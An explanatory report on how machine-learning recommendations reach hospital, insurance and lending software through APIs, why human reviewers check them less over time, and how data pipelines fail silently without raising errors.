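# Machine-learning recommendations served into operational software through APIs: automation bias and silent failure

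## How a model's recommendation reaches working software, and who checks it

A machine-learning model uses patterns in past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as how likely a patient is to return to hospital within a month or whether an insurance claim is fraudulent. Many organisations now connect such models to their operational systems, the software in which staff do and record their work, such as a hospital's electronic health record or an insurer's claims system. The model's output appears there as a recommendation, which here means anything meant to guide a decision, including a risk score, a place in a ranking, an alert or a drafted letter.

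A model's recommendation usually reaches working software through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request something from another. A phone's weather app gets its forecast this way. A reviewer normally accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation before it takes effect. For example, a claims handler who sees "possible fraud" beside a claim decides whether to pay it. But reviewers may check less than their employer assumes, and a faulty model or data feed may keep returning answers that look normal.

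*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive models built into the health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Its broad definition includes traditional statistical scores. Among the hospitals with such models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% in that year. Models that generate text were less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals had one in the record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year.

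### From a click to a decision

In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe how they connected their own models to the health record system that the company Epic supplies to Stanford's hospitals. Twelve of the models predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal, so that the hospitals could one day discourage tests whose results are predictable.

1. A clinician signs an order for, say, a sodium test. The click sets off a rule in the record software, which sends a request containing the patient's identifier to the model's address on the network. Other models can run on a timer, for instance every 15 minutes for all patients on a ward.
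2. A small program around the model uses the identifier to fetch the features from the live record, through further API calls. A feature is one input value from which the model computes its output, such as the patient's age or the number of earlier abnormal results.
3. The model computes a number, perhaps 0.83, the estimated probability of an abnormal result.
4. The API returns the number to the record software. The program also saves a copy, with the features and the time, in a separate database.
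5. A rule turns the number into something on a screen. It may fill a column in the patient list or open a window that interrupts the order. If the rule shows only scores above 0.9, a score of 0.83 changes nothing on the screen.
6. The clinician acts on what has appeared, or ignores it. In some designs the software acts by itself.

Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models on live orders for five weeks in early 2023, storing the outputs without showing them to clinicians. This is a shadow deployment, which hospitals call a silent trial. It let the researchers fairly compare the models' accuracy with what they had measured on old data, and all 12 did worse on live orders. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For sodium, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

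One possible reason is training-serving skew, a difference between how a feature was computed in training and how it is computed in live use. Stanford trained the models on a research copy of its records, several processing steps away from the live database, and had to map the data fields between the two by hand. If the research copy counts cancelled drug orders and the live feed leaves them out, the same feature means different things in each. Google similarly warns developers about using separate code for training and live use. The division of labour also makes skew harder to avoid. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, notes that the people who train a model are usually not the people who put it into production.

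To score the models, the researchers needed ground truth, which is the outcome or verified answer against which a recommendation can be scored. For a sodium test, it arrives with the result, but for a prediction of readmission within 30 days, it takes a month. If clinicians skip tests because a model predicts the results, the hospital never gets the ground truth it needs to check those predictions.

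A later Stanford project used the same infrastructure to predict the results of an expensive genetic test for blood cancers. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found that a nurse or supporting clinician usually placed the order, although the attending physician's opinion was the one that mattered. A pop-up during ordering would have reached the wrong person, so the researchers collected the physicians' estimates by email. During the study, an update to the record software changed the names of medications, which altered the model's inputs even though no one had changed the model. Its performance held up, with an AUROC of 0.77 live and 0.76 on older data.

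### What the analyst used to catch

In the older arrangement, a person handled the results of a computation before anyone acted on them. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* describes how hospital managers often depend on data analysts to query the record and prepare reports. Organisations could use predictive models the same way, with an analyst exporting the data, running the model, reading the results and writing them up. This was slow, and managers had to wait for answers that were already in the record.

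But the analyst also checked things that nobody had listed as a duty. The analyst would stop work if the blood pressure column was empty, or if the number of high-risk patients had jumped from 400 to 900 since last month's report. An analyst familiar with the model would know, for instance, that its makers had left children out of the training data, and could add a note to the report about the paediatric wards. These checks were informal and left few records, so it is hard to say how many faults they caught, and some analysts surely let bad numbers through.

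When the output goes straight to a screen, the front-line user can do part of this checking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats some decision-support software as outside its device rules. One condition is that a professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises developers to show the user any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. This can restore the check on inputs for one patient, but not the check on totals, because a nurse who opens one record at a time cannot see that the share of high scores has doubled across the hospital since Monday.

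The vendor could also check the model. According to Chang and colleagues, 80% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the supplier of their record software. A vendor should know the limits of its model better than any customer does, but it is less likely than the hospital to hear that one ward has begun to record weights in a different field.

Within the hospital, responsibility for evaluating the models is usually shared. In the same survey, three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable body. A special committee or task force was named by 66% and department leaders by 60%. IT staff came last of the groups listed, at 41%, although they are the people most likely to know that a data feed has broken. Some evaluation or monitoring after launch took place in 79% of hospitals, but only 58% covered all or most of their models, and in 18% the respondent,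 typically the chief information officer, did not know. About half of the hospitals approached answered the survey. A committee can be accountable for a model and meet only four times a year, so these figures don't show that anyone reads a given day's output as the analyst did, and for some models probably nobody checks the totals.

### Five forms of integration

How many errors a reviewer can still catch depends on what the software does with the model's prediction. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) uses "embedding" to mean the choice of who sees a prediction, when, through which interface and with what options for action. It sorts hospital systems by channel, such as pop-ups, dashboards and worklists. Sorting them by what the reviewer can see and change is more useful for understanding how predictions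 are checked, because a pop-up may contain either advice or a button that launches treatment.

| Form | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can change | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice beside the case | The whole case and the advice | Everything | The advice has no effect |
| Pre-filled default | The case, with an answer already entered | The answer, by editing it | The answer usually stands |
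| Ranked or filtered queue | The cases near the top, or only those selected | Decisions on those cases | The other cases go unexamined |
| Action needing approval | The proposed action and whatever evidence comes with it | Yes or no, sometimes the details | The action does not happen |
| Automatic action | The result, afterwards | Only what is reversible | The action has already happened |

Reviewers have the most room to judge a model's advice when it appears beside the case. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a language-model tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers a practitioner's question about one patient and links every claim to its source in the record. The reader can open the source to check what the answer says, but the links are much less useful for finding what it leaves out. *Evaluation of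 electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* examines a summary tool at UC San Diego Health that sent discharge summaries and physicians' notes from emergency and outpatient visits to OpenAI's GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. The summary could not include a fact recorded only in another kind of note.

A reviewer can change anything in a pre-filled default, but starts from the model's answer. Drafted notes are a common example. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that they were among the main uses in a one-month pilot with 28 physicians in Brussels. The strength of the default depends on what happens when the reviewer moves on without acting. MiADE, a system at University College London Hospitals, extracts diagnoses, medications and allergies from a clinician's note and offers them as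 entries for immediate verification, so it is close to the approval form. In ten weeks of 2024, it processed 1,645 documents and added 317 entries to the records of 111 patients, according to *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system*. In either case, the hospital never learns what the clinician would have entered without the suggestion.

When a model fills a review queue, reviewers can work carefully and still miss its worst errors, because they see only the cases it selects. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims in a month, of which 50 are fraudulent, and a model selects 100 for inspection. The reviewers find 30 frauds and 70 false alarms, but they don't learn of the 20 frauds among the 900 claims that were paid without review. If the model then deteriorates or fraudsters adapt, a later month might have 150 frauds, with still only 30 in the queue. The reviewers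 would see the same results in both months, although the share of fraud the model catches had fallen from 60% to 20%. A ranked list of every case has the same problem when reviewers run out of time before reaching the end.

The records can also omit the cases a model did not select. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practice, Zinkevich warns that engineers often log only the items users saw, which leaves them no data to explain why an item was never shown. The insurer can learn its miss rate only if someone inspects a sample of the unselected cases.

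When an action needs approval, the software shows the reviewer a specific step to approve. Amusa and colleagues describe an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that links to a ready-made set of orders. The clinician must tick a box to launch the orders, but this is a real check only if the clinician has the time and information to refuse. The FDA counts a prioritised list of treatment options as support for a professional's judgement. It generally does not count a specific directive as such support, though it makes allowances where only one option is clinically appropriate. It also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test of independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for such a review.

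When software acts on a recommendation automatically, a person reviews the action afterwards or not at all. For example, a bank's software takes well under a second to decline a card payment above a certain fraud score. The customer may complain about a wrong refusal, but nobody complains about a fraudulent payment that went through until the statement arrives, at the earliest.

### Errors by people and failures in software

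Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves and to neglect contrary information. A doctor shows this bias if she examines a patient and finds him well, but disregards her findings because his sepsis score is high. If she then gives him antibiotics he does not need, she makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when ward staff who have come to wait for the alert do not notice that a patient is getting worse.

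Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. A pharmacist who looked up every flagged prescription in January and looks up one in five by June has become complacent, even if every flag in June is correct. Automation bias concerns how a person weighs the recommendation against everything else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that researchers had mostly studied the two separately, although they overlap and attention is central to both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, pair incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. That pairing is useful in a laboratory, but the 2010 review counts omissions as a result of automation bias too, and an employer cannot tell from a log that records only "accepted" which of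 the two occurred.

People also reject or discount correct recommendations, which is called algorithm aversion. For example, a claims handler might pay a claim that the model had rightly marked as fraud. An override is any decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation, right or wrong, so a high override rate alone doesn't prove aversion. Nurses at two Duke hospitals ignored 86% of the alerts from one warning score, but Amusa and colleagues think low thresholds had probably triggered alerts for stable patients. Kim and colleagues showed haematologists a model's estimates in cases where they disagreed with it. The haematologists adjusted their own estimates in only 20% of those cases, and never enough to cross the 50% line. Their reluctance may have been justified, since the model and the ordering physicians had ranked cases about equally well.

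Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and true outcomes. Amusa and colleagues list a case in which a model's sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and the model was switched off for a time. Anyone who counted the alerts could at least see this change.

A silent failure is a fault that makes recommendations worse while the software reports no error. Zinkevich mentions a data table behind Google's app store, Google Play, that went six months without an update while the software kept producing recommendations. When engineers refreshed the table, the app install rate rose by 2%. In an outage, by contrast, the request fails or times out, the software shows an error or an empty field, and someone calls the help desk. But users may not be able to tell the two apart. If the software displays only scores above a threshold, a screen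 without an alert may mean that the patient is at low risk or that the model has stopped returning scores.

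## Theories of why reviewers check less

Long before machine learning reached office software, psychologists and engineers were asking why people stop checking machines. Their main explanations come from process plants and aircraft cockpits, where an operator watches automatic controls and has to step in when they go wrong. The explanations differ on whether the operator cannot keep watching, sees no need to look further, or is busy with other work. Later researchers suggested that checking less is often sensible.

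### Explanations from plants and cockpits

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who automate a process leave its operator with the impossible task of watching for rare faults. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy out readings without taking them in.

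Bainbridge also argued that operators can't fully check a computer that their employer installed because it decides faster or better than they do. They can't follow its decisions one by one, so they can only judge whether a result seems acceptable. A nurse given a readmission score that combines 200 features can ask whether 0.83 seems odd for this patient, but she can't recalculate the score. Skill is also lost over time, because people who used to run a plant by hand bring that knowledge to monitoring it, while successors who have only ever watched never acquire it. On this account, monitoring gets worse the longer a system has run well, and telling people to try harder won't help much. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than silently.

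In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka explained automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information. A claims handler who sees "low risk" beside a claim doesn't open the attachments, because the question already seems settled. The shortcut usually gives the right answer, so the handler has little reason to stop using it.

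But a handler who wrongly pays a claim may also have read the attachments and given them less weight than the label. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an attempt to distinguish this from not reading them at all. Her team gave 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and ordinary gauges disagreed, for instance about which of an aircraft's two engines was failing, and told them how reliable each source was. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. The averages for the aircraft, car and nuclear plant scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so students who were shown both sources had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong advice have usually failed to look at anything else.

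That inference is reasonable but indirect, since screens at work don't show the reliability of every source. In the car and nuclear plant scenarios, students also showed a bias towards whichever source called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. People may therefore follow an alert partly because it calls for action.

There is also evidence that advice can change how people weigh a case. *Automated decision aids* fitted people's choices and response times to a model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one has enough. Participants mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser, but they counted a highly reliable aid's advice directly as evidence. Those who did so more also reported more trust in the aid. A person who counts advice this way could look at the raw case and still need very little evidence from it before agreeing.

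Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency in terms of attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. On this account, the claims handler might open the attachments but fail to take them in because the phone is ringing. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, add from earlier reviews that people with only one task also show automation bias, and that it is more closely related to mental load than to the number of tasks. The harder a recommendation is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it unduly.

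The same handler would behave differently under each of the three accounts. On a quiet afternoon with a single queue, Parasuraman and Manzey would expect checking to recover, whereas Bainbridge would expect it to lapse after half an hour of clean claims. Showing the key attachment next to the label should help a good deal if Mosier and Skitka are right, but it helps less when the handler has no attention to spare. All three accounts could be true of different people, or of one person at different times of day.

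### A simple model of when checking pays

Reviewers might also check less because they have calculated that checking more isn't worth the effort. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call this "normative reliance". Their example is software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Readers learn from experience that an unmarked X-ray rarely contains a cancer, so they search it less thoroughly and are more likely to miss a cancer that the software has missed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formally models a similar choice, in which a person can accept the recommendation or work out the answer alone. The person will rationally accept it if the accuracy gained by working alone isn't worth the effort.

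The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A reviewer checks a recommendation when

p × d × L > c

where p is the error rate the reviewer believes the system to have, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss the reviewer bears from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose that a check finds 60% of errors, an error costs $500 and a check costs $2. At a 1% error rate, a check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $500 = $3 on average, so it pays. The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.67%.

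| True error rate | Average value of a check | What the reviewer does | Errors in 10,000 cases | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.00 | Checks | 100 | 40 |
| 0.6% | $1.80 | Does not check | 60 | 60 |
| 0.2% | $0.60 | Does not check | 20 | 20 |
| 5%, unnoticed | $15.00 | Does not check | 500 | 500 |
| 5%, noticed | $15.00 | Checks | 500 | 200 |

At an error rate of 0.2%, the reviewer is right to stop checking. Checking all 10,000 cases would cost $20,000 and prevent 12 errors worth $6,000. Without checks, 20 errors get through, compared with 40 when the rate is 1% and every case is checked. But if the rate falls from 1% to only 0.6%, just below the break-even point, the reviewer also stops checking, and the number of errors that get through rises from 40 to 60. The total cost of errors and checks still falls from $40,000 to $30,000.

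Now suppose that a silent failure raises the error rate from 0.2% to 5%. Nothing on the screen changes, so the reviewer still believes the rate is 0.2% and goes on accepting everything. This lets through 500 errors instead of the 200 that would get through with checking. Accepting everything was reasonable at the old error rate, but now it saves $20,000 on checks and costs $150,000 in additional errors.

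Reviewers who check less also learn less about the error rate, because checking was their main way to learn it. The formula counts the errors that a check catches but not what the reviewer learns from it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, makes the related point that as errors become rare, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping the user's trust in line with the system's accuracy. In the example, checking 100 random cases a month would cost $200. This would find an average of three errors a month at the 5% error rate, but only about one every eight months at 0.2%.

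Whether a reviewer who stopped checking was complacent depends on how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* derives the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation, which is the same however reliable the automation is. In the checking model, reliability alone can determine how much checking is right. Whether a reviewer counts as complacent therefore depends partly on which losses the modeller includes.

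Even a reviewer who correctly weighs the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake may decide worse with advice than without it, because the advice comes first and can make further search seem not worthwhile. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that this can happen when decisions are judged only by their quality, regardless of effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt had earlier proved that predictions never lower decision quality in a simpler setting, with two possible states of the world, two possible actions and a particular formula for the effort of acquiring information, but many real reviews have more options.

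### Where the assumptions break down

The model assumes that the reviewer bears the loss. If a wrong payment costs the insurer $500, but the handler minds the resulting trouble with a manager only as much as losing $50, the handler's break-even error rate rises from 0.67% to 6.7%. This handler wouldn't check at an error rate of 5%, even after learning of the failure. Some reviewers have the opposite problem, because they get the blame for a system's errors.

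Announcing that reviewers are accountable may not increase the loss they feel. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Similarly, Skitka found that among 39 students who used an automated monitoring aid, those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both omission and commission.

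The same students' behaviour is hard to explain with any theory based on calculation. They estimated that the aid flagged about 81% of events, when it actually flagged 94%, and still missed more of the events it failed to flag than students who had no aid. If they had been weighing the effort of checking against the risk of error, their low estimate should have made them check more. Perhaps errors had no consequences for them, or the joystick task that ran throughout took up their attention. Alberdi and colleagues likewise found signs of automation bias among X-ray readers who said they distrusted the software. They point out that a reader who must explain away many false marks has less time to search the rest of the image, which can cause missed cancers even if the reader doesn't trust the software.

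Errors also cluster, which can't be seen from an average rate. Suppose all 20 errors at the 0.2% rate fall among 500 claims from one region, whose data arrive in a different format. The error rate there is 4%, and a check is worth $12. A reviewer who goes by the average checks none of these claims, although checking all 500 would cost $1,000 and catch 12 errors worth $6,000. In medicine, Alberdi and colleagues warn that a tool that lowers the risk for the average patient can raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. However, ten wrong answers in a morning are easier to notice than ten in a year, provided the same person sees them.

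Reviewers may become less likely to find an error as errors become rarer. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests this, and the errors that remain after a model improves may be the ones that look most like correct answers. If a check finds only 30% of errors, it saves $1.50 at a 1% error rate, which is less than it costs. Lack of practice could also make reviewers miss more errors. A reviewer who resumes checking after the silent failure but now finds only 30% of errors misses 350 of the 500.

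Real checks also vary in length. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who keeps checking until another minute is not worth the errors it is likely to find. The worker therefore stops when a certain number of errors remain, however many there were at the start. If the machine-learning model becomes more accurate, the check gets shorter but the same number of errors gets through, until errors are so rare that the worker should not check at all. This result depends on how quickly checking finds errors, and under other assumptions the number that gets through changes gradually as accuracy improves. The paper also predicts that outputs that are easier to verify, such as those with sources, would reduce both the number of missed errors and the time spent checking.

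### When there is no time to check

Under the formula, the reviewer can check every case worth checking, but the working day may be too short. A reviewer who handles 400 recommendations in seven hours has 63 seconds for each, without a break. Suppose that reading and accepting a recommendation takes 20 seconds and checking it properly takes another two minutes, which costs the $2 used in the model at $60 an hour. Accepting all 400 takes 2 hours and 13 minutes. The remaining time is enough for 143 checks, so even a conscientious reviewer has to accept the other 257 recommendations unchecked.

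At a 5% error rate, every check is worth $15, so the reviewer should check every recommendation. Reviewers who have time to check only 143 of every 400, chosen at random, catch about 107 of the 500 errors in 10,000 cases and let 393 through. With these timings, a reviewer who had to check every recommendation could handle 180 a day. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces over-reliance to an organisation's policies and training as well as to individual users, and a daily quota is one such policy.

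## How a recommendation pipeline can be wrong without reporting an error

Reviewers who have stopped checking, or have no time to check, depend on error messages to learn that something is wrong, but ordinary software monitoring produces few of the messages they need. It measures whether a service is running, how quickly it replies and how many requests fail. It may also check the format of each reply, such as whether a score lies between 0 and 1. A model with a broken input can pass all these checks because its formula turns almost any set of numbers into a valid score. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, points out that a service can stay available and return valid replies while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse.

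Several of these ideas come from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They borrowed the term "technical debt", meaning the extra work that a quick solution causes later, and argued that machine learning adds debt that is hard to find by inspecting code because it lies in the data and in the connections between systems. The paper is based on engineering experience and doesn't measure how common each fault is.

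### A customer who leaves the queue

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide which customers its staff should call because they may default. The model has one feature, the number of late payments in the past year:

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.8 × late payments

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A customer with three late payments has log-odds of −2.0 + 2.4 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.60. This probability is above the review threshold of 0.5, so her case enters the queue.

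Now the lookup that fetches her payment history fails and returns 0. Her log-odds become −2.0 and her score becomes 0.12. Her case leaves the queue, so nobody sees it. A reviewer who opened it would find the same score as for a customer with a perfect record.

The totals hardly change either. Suppose 5% of customers have three late payments, the rest have none, and the fault affects 10% of requests at random. Of 10,000 requests, 500 concern customers with three late payments, and 50 of those drop out of the queue. The other 950 faulty requests concern customers who really have no late payments, so their scores are still correct. The average score falls only from 0.143 to 0.141. The queue shrinks from 500 to 450, a clearer sign of the fault, but staff may assume it was just a good month.

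Faults elsewhere in the pipeline can remove the same customer from the queue.

| Fault | What happens | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model receives her three late payments | 0.60 |
| Missing data returned as zero | The lookup fails and the model receives 0 | 0.12 |
| Changed definition | The billing system starts to count only payments more than 30 days late, and she has one | 0.23 |
| Stale feature | The table is a week old, and her third late payment was yesterday | 0.40 |
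| Training-serving skew | The training data covered all her accounts, but the live code reads only one, with two late payments | 0.40 |
| New model, old threshold | A retrained model starts from −2.5 instead of −2.0 | 0.48 |
| Fallback value | The model times out and the software fills in the average score | 0.14 |

### Faults in the data

Programmers replace missing values because many models can't compute anything from an empty field, and a crash would hold up the work. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how this replacement goes wrong at a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The pipeline matches subscribers to their listening records by an identifier. If some identifiers stop matching, it fills the listening counts with zeros, and people who listen every day look as if they have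 lost interest. The fault at the lender lowers scores, but this one raises them, so staff would at least see extra cases.

The visible symptom is a rise in the share of zeros, from 95% to 95.5% in the lender's case. No error appears, because zero is a permitted value and the step that replaced missing values with zeros worked as intended. One practitioner in the study *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) recalled discovering that "one of the features wasn't sent to us, it was empty".

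Upstream teams also change the data they send. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists owners renaming, dropping or converting columns to another data type, often without notice, and source systems starting to fill in fields differently. A missing column will often stop the pipeline, which makes the problem obvious, but a change in what a field means won't stop it. If an amount field switches from dollars to cents, each value is still a number in the right column, and only someone who knows what a normal amount looks like would notice the error.

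A model's recommendations can get worse when another team corrects one of its inputs. Sculley and colleagues give the case of an input that has always been somewhat wrong, so the model has learned to allow for the error. In another of their examples, a company adopts new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model too. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still relies on for some products. The team that makes such a change tests its own system and finds that it works, and the model's owners have no reason to test because they have changed nothing.

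A stale feature is one whose value was once correct but is now out of date. This can happen when a nightly job fails to refresh a table and the pipeline keeps reading the previous copy, as happened at Google Play. Pipelines that process events as they arrive can also fall behind, so that the totals omit the latest events. The database still responds at its usual speed, and averages are little help because last week's customers look much like this week's. To detect the problem, someone has to compare the same customers' records on two dates and check whether they have stopped changing.

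The harm from such faults depends heavily on the model. Leest and colleagues introduced them into real datasets and compared accuracy with and without each fault. For a model that predicts trip length, changes to category codes, scales or cut-off values shifted R² (where 1 is a perfect prediction) by 0.69 on average. Missing values shifted it by 0.07, and backlogs that peaked at 10 or 20 minutes shifted it by less than 0.01. For the streaming service's model, missing values did more harm than changed codes.

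The number of records a fault affects is also a poor guide to which fault to repair first. The researchers ran the streaming model through twelve simulated weeks with five faults. In week 6, the table of user profiles failed to match for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little because a changed payment code was doing more harm. By week 12, refreshing a stale table would have lowered F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. Real incidents may be more complicated than these simulated ones.

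Training-serving skew makes recommendations worse from the first day, so a monitor that detects change won't catch it because there was never a good period to compare with. In the Stanford trial, Corbin and colleagues suspected that some data that seemed available at prediction time in the research copy were not accessible in the live record.

Ruling out skew can take a lot of work. SPARRA, a score used by Scottish general practitioners, estimates a patient's risk of emergency admission to hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how the score's developers built a new version in a secure environment but, for privacy reasons, could not take the trained model out. They rebuilt the data processing from scratch elsewhere, worked on it until every feature matched perfectly, and then retrained the model. A team that compares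 only the final accuracy could miss a mismatch that affects a small group of patients.

### Drift without a broken part

Drift can occur without any fault in the software. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) defines concept drift as a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. In one of its examples, visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data behind a shop's customer model. Three different causes could produce the same input statistics. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have shifted the mix for a week, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or the data feed may be broken.

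Concept drift may not show up in the inputs. If a large local employer closes, customers with no late payments may start to default far more often, but the lender's model keeps scoring them 0.12 until someone compares scores with outcomes. The streaming service waits 37 days to learn whether a subscriber has left, and a lender may wait months for a default. Until then, the recommendations can be wrong while every available number looks normal.

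Accuracy figures can mislead even when the outcomes are known. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 in the later years, so it ranked patients as well as before. But the average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every patient's estimated risk is too high by the same amount. A manager who adds up those risks to plan beds would still get too high a total.

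### A changed model or a substitute score

Sculley and colleagues warned about thresholds that people set by hand and leave in place when the model changes. Suppose fewer of the lender's customers have defaulted lately, and retraining lowers the starting value from −2.0 to −2.5. The new model ranks customers exactly as the old one did, and its probabilities may be more accurate, but all 500 customers with three late payments now fall just below the 0.5 threshold. An empty queue would probably prompt a phone call, but in a real population with a wide range of scores, only the cases near the threshold would disappear.

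The threshold is often a setting in the operational system, which another team runs, so tests of the model alone don't cover it. Resetting it by hand can also be impractical when models are updated often. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, examined 3,000 pipelines at Google and found that they updated their models an average of seven times a day, though only about one retraining in four led to a deployment.

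An organisation that rents a language model may not know that the model has changed. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that a request can name either a fixed, dated version or a general alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider may later point to a newer version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers change a model's weights, safety rules and serving equipment without changing the API's address. The model may then refuse requests it used to answer, or make more mistakes, even though the customer's code has not changed.

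A newer model can also do worse with an old prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested this on judging whether search results are relevant. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini and kept one of the prompts, the new model misjudged 28.0% of the cases that the old model had judged correctly. That figure doesn't count any cases that only the new model got right, and the losses varied with the prompt and the model family. Returning to the older version after a successful upgrade could lose more correct judgments than the upgrade did.

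The organisation's own staff can cause the same problem by editing the prompt. If an insurer adds "keep it short" to its instructions for summarising claims, the summaries might leave out policy exclusions while still being fluent and arriving on time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that small wording changes can also alter the output's format and break the program that reads it. That failure is easier to catch because the program may report an error.

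Fallback values hide failures by design. A programmer expects the model to be slow sometimes, so the software uses a default after, say, two seconds to avoid a blank screen. If the lender's default is the long-run average score of 0.143 and 10% of requests time out at random, the average score stays the same, but the queue loses 50 of its 500 cases. The error count may also stay at zero, because the software catches the time-out before anyone can count it. A separate label for "no prediction" would reveal the problem if the operational system has somewhere to display it.

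Language models are another reason to have fallbacks, because providers retire old versions. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications and found that four in five moves away from a retired model came after it had stopped responding, and that the failures were often silent. Some organisations also send requests through a gateway, a program that chooses between several providers. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) suggest that a gateway could silently substitute a cheaper model. None of the five documented failures in their catalogue involves this, so it is better treated as a risk than as a known problem.

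### Consumers the owners do not know about

Other teams can easily reuse a stored score. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that read a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, the lender's marketing department might find the table of risk scores and offer a higher credit limit to everyone below 0.2. When the payment lookup fails, the customer with three late payments gets 0.12, so she would leave the review queue and also receive an offer to borrow more.

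The people who could recognise the fault are then unlikely to see its effects. Marketing's software has read a valid table and sent valid letters. If the model's owners find the fault, they will correct the review queue and not think of the letters. Improving the model is also risky, because a new version that suits the review queue may put the wrong customers below marketing's limit. Sculley and colleagues think such uses are hard to discover unless the owners restrict access from the start. Models also feed other models, which Xin and colleagues describe as increasingly common at Google, although in their examples the pipeline records the connection.

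### Language models that fetch their own inputs

In a common arrangement called retrieval, a program searches the organisation's documents and adds the passages it finds to a language model's prompt. The search runs on an index, a copy of the documents prepared in advance. If a hospital changed its dosing policy in March and last rebuilt the index in January, the model can quote the old policy accurately and link to a genuine document. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) groups this fault with silent truncation, in which the software cuts a prompt that is too long and the model answers without the missing part.

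Earlier parts of a conversation can vanish too. Pandey and Singh, of the company Metriqual, found this when they tested a gateway under heavy load. Two requests from the same conversation each read the history, added a turn and wrote the result back, so the later write erased the turn the other had added. Both requests returned HTTP 200, the standard code for success. The researchers noticed only because a separate measure of the model's consistency had dropped.

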